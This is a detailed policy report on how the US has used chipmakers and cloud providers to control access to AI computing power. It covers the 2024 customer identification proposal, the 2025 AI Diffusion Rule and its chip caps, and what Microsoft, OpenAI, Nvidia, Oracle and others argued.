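# How US technology companies changed their positions on controlling access to AI computing power after January 2025

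## What compute gatekeeping is and where companies stood before January 2025

Compute gatekeeping means using the firms that make, host or rent out AI chips to control who may use large amounts of computing power, or "compute". A government that wants some control over powerful AI can place duties on the fairly few companies whose hardware is needed to build it, which is easier than watching everyone who might try. Between 2021 and January 2025, the US government wrote or drafted several rules based on this idea, and some of the largest American technology companies asked it to go further.

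The second Trump administration, which took office on January 20, 2025, revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI, rescinded its broadest chip rule and turned to promoting exports. But by late 2026 it had brought back licensing for remote use of American chips by companies from China and certain other countries. To judge how far technology companies moved during that period, this report compares their positions with what they asked for before 2025.

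### Why chips are easier to control than software

An AI developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its reporting threshold for a single model at 10^26 operations. The H100, the chip behind many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Nvidia's specifications. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take one H100 about 3,200 years and 100,000 of them about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its peak speed. Anyone training a model at this scale needs either a very large data center or a contract with someone who has one.

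Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why regulators can use this dependence. Several of them worked at OpenAI at the time but did not write on its behalf. Big clusters are hard to hide, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can shut others out of it, in the crudest case by pulling the network cable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run, and very few companies can make the chips.

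Data and algorithms have almost none of these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict RSA encryption. By contrast, a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time.

Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses in this approach. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so controlling chips does little to stop someone who already has a copy. Some dangerous systems, such as specialized military ones, may never need much compute. Better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given result, and controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply. They also worry about privacy and about concentrating power in few hands, and they would exempt small-scale computing. Gatekeeping is therefore most effective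 for large training runs and for services with very many users.

### From chipmaker to AI developer

The AI chip supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chip production relies on. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design the chips and sell them, often through companies that assemble servers. Buyers install them in data centers. Some buyers are cloud providers, which rent out the servers, and AI developers are among their largest customers.

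A few companies dominate each stage of the AI chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, above 90%. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share at about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that the main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google second at roughly a fifth. The later figure is lower partly because it includes chips such as Google's own, which are not graphics processors. By either measure, a rule that covers two or three American designers covers most of the world's supply.

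Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies, which run data centers on the largest scale, are usually called hyperscalers. All but Meta are also large cloud providers; Meta has no cloud division and uses its chips itself.

Compute gatekeeping depends on AI developers using chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and that Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. A regulator could reach either developer through these suppliers. That does not work for Google DeepMind because it presumably trains mostly on its parent company's machines, which makes the gatekeeper and the customer the same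 firm.

Early proposals tried to close this gap. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) defines compute providers broadly enough to include large technology companies that use their own chips internally. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that an AI company should not escape oversight by not calling itself a customer.

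Epoch AI observed in 2026 that most computing capacity probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. A duty covering every cloud customer would mainly affect customers with no plans to train a frontier model, so the academic proposals focus on those above some threshold of use.

### Three kinds of duty

The lightest duty requires a cloud provider to identify its customers and report some of them to the government. Banks already do this under anti-money-laundering rules, and airlines check and record their passengers. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers already hold much of the necessary information because they bill for usage and monitor their hardware. With this information, a provider could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and estimate how much compute the job has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and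 data to find out what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

A heavier duty requires a license or approval before chips change hands or reach a data center. Under US export controls, the seller first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to fall under the rules, then checks the destination and who is behind the purchase. If these call for a license, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gave examples of how the October 2023 version would apply. BIS would probably refuse a license to sell an H100 to a buyer in China or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. It would probably approve the same chip for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. It would review a sale to a German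 subsidiary of China's Tencent case by case. The government can also approve a data center operator in advance so that it doesn't have to apply for every shipment, a method that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 relied on for most of the world.

The heaviest duty would fall on AI developers, who would need a license to train or release a model above a certain size or capability. Executive Order 14110 called for reports from developers of the largest models but did not require licenses. Licensing would still rely on cloud providers. In the scheme Heim and colleagues describe, a provider could turn away a customer who lacks a license or refuse to run an unlicensed model. A licensing agency would also struggle to catch an unlicensed training run unless someone was already keeping records of who rents large clusters.

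All of this assumes that customers cannot go elsewhere. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on other countries adopting something similar, since otherwise AI work may move to places with looser rules. They also accept that oversight could make it harder for American cloud providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. Both worries are as much commercial as technical, and cloud companies had raised the one about foreign sales before any of these papers appeared.

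### Total processing performance

Chip rules need a number that separates restricted chips from ordinary ones. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in its export regulations, most recently restated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

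The official formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. A "Mac" is one multiplication followed by one addition, which the industry counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed printed on a chip's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from making a chip look slower or faster by quoting its speed for a different number format.

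For the H100 the data sheet figure needs one correction. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the main version, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense calculations, without the shortcut. That halves the figure to 1,979 trillion, the same number that appears in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. The result is

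1,979 × 8 = 15,832

or about 15,800. The 16-bit speed gives the same answer, because it is half as high and the numbers are twice as long. Where the results differ between formats, BIS takes the highest.

A data center chip falls into the most tightly controlled class at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The threshold drops to 1,600 for chips with a high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. According to CSET, officials added the density test to catch weaker chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, without restricting gaming cards and discontinued models. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which fits the 1,600 figure.

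Regulators can add up TPP across a shipment; ten thousand H100s total about 158 million. The export regulations, in the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, still require license applicants for AI hardware to state such a total. TPP doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running trained models, yet its TPP is no higher. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory under a separate entry.

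### The legal tools

The legal authority for compute gatekeeping came from two executive orders and one body of trade regulation. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. It was meant to curb hacking by attackers who rented American servers and dropped them before investigators arrived. Executive Order 14110 extended the effort to AI and called for providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. Providers did not have to comply with either requirement until Commerce finished a regulation, and the department did not issue its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), until January 2024.

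The export regulations were already in force, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover the movement of goods, software and technology across borders and between owners. They don't cover remote access well, because a customer who rents a chip in a distant data center never takes delivery of it. CSET noted in 2023 that Chinese companies barred from buying advanced chips could still rent them from cloud providers, including American ones.

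### What companies wanted in 2023 and 2024

The following positions are history, and several come from a few months in 2023 when Congress was holding hearings on ChatGPT and its rivals.

Microsoft had the most detailed plan. In May 2023 it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which called for licenses both for the most capable AI models and for the data centers that train and run them. Operators would have to meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity to get a license. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would run only in licensed facilities. Microsoft also wanted to apply "know your customer", a phrase borrowed from banking, to access to powerful models. Microsoft, a hyperscaler, was therefore volunteering to be a gatekeeper under all three kinds of duty. The offer was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because Microsoft could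 absorb the cost of a license much more easily than a small competitor could.

OpenAI's proposals focused on developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licenses. Asked how to set the threshold, he said the amount of compute would be the easiest measure but a test of capabilities would be better. Later that month, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international inspection body for the most advanced systems and said tracking compute and energy use could help it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasized hardware in Senate testimony that July. He asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models themselves, and to set up a regime for testing and auditing new models.

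Cloud providers had a more practical concern, the cost of identity checks. Commerce received 21 comments when it first asked about these checks in 2021. According to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), commenters generally supported verifying customers, but most expected substantial compliance costs. Some asked to adjust the checks to the risk, others hoped to be exempt if they followed good security practice, and some warned that the threat of restrictions on foreign accounts would send business to foreign clouds. BIS did not name the commenters in this summary, and their requests suggest they were a mixed group, so the summary is a rough guide to the industry's views and not evidence of what Amazon or Google in particular wanted. The 2024 proposal opened another round of comments, which ran until April 29 of that year.

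Nvidia was the outlier. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, warned investors in June 2023 that if the US banned sales of data center chips to China, American industry would in the long run permanently lose the chance to compete and lead there. That September, its chief scientist, William Dally, told the Senate that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. His claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own market share at the time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank critical of chip sales to China, later estimated that Chinese factories would make only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, which also suggests a chokepoint, at least in hardware. Dally's claim is more plausible for software, which anyone can send around the world.

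Nvidia redesigned its chips to keep selling them in China under US export controls. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia reduced the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and legally sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS considered such chips nearly as good for training, so in October 2023 it brought them under control by dropping connection speed from its criteria. Nvidia announced three more models for China the following month.

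| Company or group | Date | Customer identification | Chips and data centers | Developers and training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 2023 | In favor | Proposed licensed AI data centers | Proposed licenses for the most capable models |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | No stated position in the testimony | Saw tracking of compute as a help to inspectors | Proposed a licensing agency |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | No stated position in the testimony | Wanted a secure supply chain | Wanted testing and auditing |
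| Commenters on Commerce's first inquiry | 2021 | Generally in favor, with worries about cost and lost business | Outside the inquiry | Outside the inquiry |
| Nvidia | June and September 2023 | No stated position in these remarks | Warned against a ban on sales to China | Doubted that anyone controls a chokepoint |

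## Rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department published a detailed proposal to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but it appears never to have made the proposal binding. From May 2025, the government instead relied on warnings about existing export controls, under which a company's obligations depend on what it knows about its customers.

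### Who had to check whom

The proposal by the Department of Commerce (2024) covered every US person or company offering "infrastructure as a service", the part of the cloud business in which customers rent processing power, storage or networks and run their own software on them. It included resellers and providers of free trials, and it set no minimum size. Providers would have to check a foreigner renting one small server just as they would a company renting thousands of H100s, because the original purpose was to catch hackers, who don't need much computing power.

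The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers a core group of cloud providers. The high figure also includes every American telecommunications reseller, although the bureau thought the rule would probably not affect most of them.

The proposed rule excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, as several commenters had requested in 2021. A subsidiary in Ireland, for example, would not have had to verify its customers' identities as a provider in its own right. But if it resold access to its parent's servers, it would probably have counted as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have had to make it run the same checks.

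### The identity check

A provider first had to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. Beneficial owners were defined as individuals who own at least 25% of a company or have substantial control over it. If any of them was not a US person, the provider had to collect the customer's name, street address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It also had to record the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

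The provider then had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, but it needed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Each provider could design procedures to suit its own risks. It had to decide in advance what to do if the checks failed, such as refusing the account or allowing restricted use in the meantime. It had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify to Commerce every year that its program was up to date.

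Some customers buy from a reseller and never deal with the provider, so providers had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings had 30 days to end the relationship.

A provider could ask Commerce to exempt it from the identity checks if it instead set up a program to detect abuse of its services. The program had to check for warning signs such as suspicious identity papers or unusual activity, and cooperation with law enforcement counted in the provider's favor. The exemption did not cover the reports on AI training described below.

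The bureau estimated the total cost at about $271,000 to $172 million a year. Even the high figure averages less than $100,000 for each of the 1,837 firms, a negligible amount for the largest providers. But the estimate covers only staff time, for work such as writing procedures and checking customers, and excludes any business that providers might lose. Some commenters also doubted that the checks would work, saying that experienced hackers know how to get around them.

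### Reports on large training runs

A provider also had to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for such a model later and suggested they might include an amount of compute. The report had to give the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It also had to explain how the customer protected its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and list any breaches that had exposed them in the previous four years.

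Commerce's examples include some deals that don't look like ordinary cloud rental. In one, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The investor must file a report if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and must report the deal if it finds partway through that the model will be more capable than planned.

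The rule would not have required anyone to get permission before training a model. A foreign customer could have started training before the provider's report reached Commerce, which could then have asked the provider for more information. Providers would not have had to report on American customers, so the government would have learned nothing under the rule about OpenAI or Anthropic training their own models on rented servers.

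### What Commerce could forbid

The commerce secretary could also prohibit or restrict accounts for people in a foreign country where significant numbers of people used American cloud services for cyberattacks or sold those services to attackers. The secretary could do the same to a particular foreign person or company with a pattern of such conduct. The secretary had to explain either step in writing and consider whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. Providers had at least 180 days before they had to act, and the restrictions lapsed after a year unless the secretary extended them.

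Training a powerful model was not in itself a ground for such a ban, but Commerce could assess the risk of foreign training runs on a provider's servers and then recommend measures to the provider. It could also review a deal under its existing powers over technology supply chains. A provider that broke the rules faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and willful violations could lead to prison.

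The 2021 warning that such bans would send customers to foreign clouds is reasonable for ordinary web hosting, since customers who dislike the paperwork can easily rent a similar server elsewhere. It is weaker for large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and a foreign cloud that wants comparable chips will usually have to buy them from an American designer, so the US government can attach conditions to that sale as well. This argument will weaken if other countries start making competitive chips in large numbers, and it doesn't address the risk to small American providers whose foreign customers only want web hosting.

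### Two executive orders, one of them revoked

The proposal was based on two executive orders. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The identity checks, the exemptions and the power to restrict accounts came from Trump's Executive Order 13984. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers check their customers.

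Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025. Cloud providers did not have to change anything, because the proposal had never taken effect. The revocation removed the instruction behind the training reports, so Commerce would now need some other authority to demand them. The basic identity check was unaffected because it never depended on the Biden order. The position of resellers is less clear. Executive Order 13984 also covers people who sublease cloud services, so Commerce could argue that it supports at least some checks on resellers' customers.

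Executive Order 13984 was separate from Biden's order and was not repealed when his was revoked. It is probably still in force, since no repeal is known.

The proposal's status is harder to establish. Twice a year, federal agencies publish an agenda of the rules they are working on. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reported that the proposal was still on the agenda three weeks before Trump took office. A law firm's summary of the agenda from September 2025, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not mention it. The summary does list a cloud rule, but that rule concerns services supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control, not the customers of American providers.

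Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the July 2026 agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the customer identification proposal among the short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. Commerce may have dropped the proposal, but the firm was summarizing rules that affect international trade and may have left it out.

### Guidance in place of a rule

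On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 2026). BIS issued several guidance documents the same day, two of which matter for cloud providers.

One is a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS (2025) was concerned with training on behalf of companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries in a group that the United States places under an arms embargo. It described three situations in which someone might need a license:

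- An exporter sends advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- A foreign cloud provider that already has the chips lets someone use them for such training. The export regulations treat a change of user or purpose as a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are.
- A US person provides support, or performs a contract or service, knowing that it may assist such training.

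The statement is not entirely clear about how much a company has to know. It begins with a general condition that the company knows the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the three situations mention only knowledge that the training is for a company from one of these countries. Crowell & Moring and Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* both treat the purpose of the model as part of the test. On that reading, an American provider could still help a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant without a license.

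A provider can't protect itself by asking its customers no questions. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* points out that knowledge under the export regulations includes "an awareness of a high probability", and BIS warned companies not to "self-blind". BIS added that foreign companies acting against US interests could be put on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule. Foreign parties on that list need a license to receive American goods.

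The other document, on diversion, mainly covers chip sales. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* lists some of its warning signs, such as a customer that never bought advanced chips before October 2022 or is evasive about its parent company. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, sellers should also ask the data center receiving the chips to confirm that the buyer may operate there, and look more closely at any site with 10 megawatts or more of capacity for servers with advanced chips, which is enough to run several thousand H100s.

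These checks resemble customer identification, but much of the work has moved from the cloud provider to its chip supplier. They are also not binding in the way the 2024 proposal would have been. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the documents are not regulations but raise the standard of care that BIS expects. A company that ignores a warning sign would find it harder to argue later that it didn't know.

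### Whether renting out chips needed a license

One legal reading was that no export control restricted cloud rental as such in June 2025. The policy statement partly supports this reading. It did not ban rentals to Chinese companies or require a license for them in general. It also covered only training, so a Chinese company that used rented chips to run a finished model fell outside all three situations.

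But renting out chips was free of export controls only until the provider had good reason to suspect a forbidden use. For example, an American provider that agrees to host a training run, knowing that the resulting model is for Chinese military intelligence, is performing a service of the kind BIS described. It may need a license even though no chip has moved.

The government would also have learned much less under the policy statement than under the 2024 proposal. If a French company had trained a very large model on American servers, the proposal could have required the provider to report it, whatever the company's intentions. Under the policy statement, BIS would learn of a training run only if someone applied for a license or its own investigators found out. This remained the case until BIS introduced licenses linked to remote access in November 2026.

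### Checking who owns the customer

A seller that checks only a buyer's name can miss who owns the buyer. Entity List restrictions on a company historically did not extend to its subsidiaries, so a listed company could try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. The Treasury already applied a similar 50% test to its own sanctions list, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*.

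The rule took effect immediately, which Fenwick says created difficulties for businesses without ready access to ownership information. The industry objects that such checks cost too much. Tracing shareholders through several holding companies can be slow, and a buyer with something to hide won't help. The objection is stronger for small exporters than for large ones, which should already have staff or software for similar checks under Treasury sanctions. Even large exporters would need new data, because the rule uses different lists from Treasury's. The 2024 cloud proposal would have gone further in one respect, by covering individuals who owned as little as 25% of a customer.

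The rule affected access to computing power mainly by restricting chip sales. It could stop a listed company's subsidiary from buying H100s for its own data center, but renting them still did not count as an export.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year, starting November 10, 2025 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes the suspension as one of several concessions in trade talks with China, although it applied to buyers from every country.

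Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signaled in September 2026 that the pause would continue while the two governments worked on a broader deal, according to Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the pause through January 10, 2027. The rule may still return, since the July 2026 agenda listed a final version among the rules expected within a year.

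| | 2024 customer identification proposal | May 2025 policy statement | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters, foreign cloud providers and US persons | Mainly exporters |
| What triggered the duty | A foreign customer | Knowledge of a forbidden use | A buyer at least half owned by listed companies |
| What they had to do | Verify identity, keep records and report some training runs | Seek a license where one was required | Check ownership and seek a license where one was required |
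| Legal force | A proposal, apparently never finished | Guidance on existing controls | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |

### What cloud companies said

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, opposed the customer identification proposal as written. In comments dated April 29, 2024, it asked Commerce to gather more evidence and define its terms better before imposing any new requirement. It argued that the definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope and that the proposal ignored how access to customer information works in the market. It also wanted Commerce to promote industry-vetted abuse-prevention programs before adopting the rule.

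It also complained that Commerce gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" program had to contain, although commenters in 2021 had asked for that flexibility. A flexible rule is cheaper for providers to follow, but it leaves them less certain that they have done enough, which mattered because the proposal carried heavy penalties.

The coalition's comments are much more critical than those from 2021, but this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. One trade group wrote them in response to a detailed text, while the earlier commenters were responding only to an idea.

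The proposal's history also doesn't show whether Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle changed their views on customer identification in 2025 and 2026. Its last known comment period closed nearly nine months before Trump took office, and companies had little reason to restate their positions while the proposal was stalled. Microsoft had supported "know your customer" rules for powerful AI in 2023, before Commerce published a proposed rule that would have applied to it. If Microsoft did not repeat that support after January 2025, that would not mean it had withdrawn it.

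## Country tiers and chip caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule openly divided the industry, unlike the customer identification proposal, which faded with little public argument. BIS issued the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, capped how many most countries could import, and set security conditions for large data centers abroad. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to meet the hardest security standards.

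The Diffusion Rule was an "interim final rule", a type of rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments. The rule had two halves, limits on chip quantities and conditions on data centers. This section discusses them separately because many of the companies that took a position cared much more about one than the other.

### Three tiers of countries

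BIS set a worldwide license requirement for chips and then relaxed it for favored countries. In the regulation's text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the top tier consists of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a license if they first signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies based elsewhere without BIS's permission.

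The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti and South Sudan. BIS would normally refuse any license for this tier.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, usually counted as about 120 countries, although Oracle counted about 143. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked the rule in three essays as it developed. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, listed Switzerland and Poland among the favored countries in a December draft. By January, both had dropped to the middle tier, alongside Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, complained that the rule put Israel in the same category as Yemen.

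### What the caps came to in chips

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the cap in H100s was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

or about 50,000, which matches the conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). It was a running total for the three years and not an annual allowance. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and neither did weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that.

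A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such an agreement would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts.

Small purchases did not count against the cap. A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license if it signed a certificate.

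| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One nationally approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The cap would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's newer GB200 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That gives it a TPP of about 40,000, so a country could have imported fewer than 20,000 of them. Glueck had predicted that chips would improve too fast for the caps. The country would not have lost computing power, since 20,000 GB200s provide as much as 50,000 H100s,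 but the cap was fixed until 2027 and did not allow for growing demand.

At peak speed, a capped country's allowance of 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, in a little over three weeks. A country that put its whole allowance in one place could therefore have trained a very large model.

### The route for approved data centers

A country could host more chips than its cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security offered "validated end user" status to data center operators that accepted its conditions, and their chips would not count toward any country's cap, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

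Universal status was open to companies based in the top tier, including the American hyperscalers. After one approval, an operator could send chips to its own data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier without a license for each shipment. In return it had to limit where it put them:

- An American operator had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States.
- No operator could place more than 25% outside the top tier.
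- No operator could place more than 7% in any single country outside the top tier.

An approved American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Poland. Poland could also have hosted similar shares from other approved companies, plus another 50,000 chips under its own cap.

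A company could spread its 25% over dozens of countries by building smaller sites, although these may cost more to run. Glueck's figure of three and a half countries, which comes from dividing 25% by 7%, applies only to a company that puts the maximum in each one. Glueck's stronger objection was that, under percentage limits, a company that installed more chips in the United States could automatically send more abroad, even though the risk in the receiving country had not changed. The percentages make more sense as a way of keeping most computing power in the United States than as a measure of risk.

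Companies based in either of the top two tiers could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names the Emirati company G42 as a possible applicant. An approved company could have deployed up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027, more than six times the ordinary country cap.

### Security conditions and model weights

Approved operators had to meet many conditions, whichever status they held. The main one was security consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside auditor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet staff, protect chips in transit, and report the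 number and location of their chips twice a year.

An operator also could not have links to the militaries of bottom-tier countries, and it had to stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from Chinese companies. It could not train the most powerful closed models outside top-tier countries or rent out chips to companies based outside those countries for training such models, but it could rent out chips for running finished models.

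The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Perkins Coie puts the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Sending a closed model's weights to another country would require a license if the model was above that threshold, and BIS would normally refuse one for recipients based outside the top tier. An American company could still keep such weights in its own secure data center in a middle-tier country and let customers there use the model over a network.

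The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The compute threshold would also rise as open models improved, so BIS would not control a closed model trained with less compute than it took to match the best open one. Glueck found it absurd that a dangerous model would escape control once its developer published it. BIS could reply that an export license is useless for a model already on the internet, but the control still did nothing about the risks of open models.

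### What each company objected to

Nvidia rejected the whole rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, wrote that it would do nothing to improve US security and would weaken American competitiveness. He did not distinguish the caps from the security conditions or suggest a replacement. He also objected that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. This was misleading, because a license exception generally allowed companies to export chips to any country outside the bottom tier if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centers.

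The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, objected in its January *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that officials had rushed the rule out days before a change of president, without meaningful advice from industry. In April, *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) disputed the government's claim that the rule addressed only the starkest risks, describing it as a worldwide licensing regime with country quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products".

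Oracle objected to the rule's use of the FedRAMP High security standard. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, argued that the standard was designed for government data and that ordinary commercial data centers had no reason to meet it. A month later, Glueck added that no data center abroad could qualify, because one of the standard's controls requires a location under US jurisdiction. BIS probably did not intend that result, since the approval was mainly meant to allow data centers abroad and the rule required only security "consistent with" the standard. But a company about to spend billions of dollars on a site would reasonably want the requirement to be clearer.

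Oracle accepted some controls. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck agreed that the United States must control the use of chips abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction and frontier models. He suggested that the government regulate only very large data centers, after finding out where they are, who controls them and who their customers are. This is a form of compute gatekeeping, close to what academics had proposed in 2023 and 2024. In February, he asked the government to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal open to comment.

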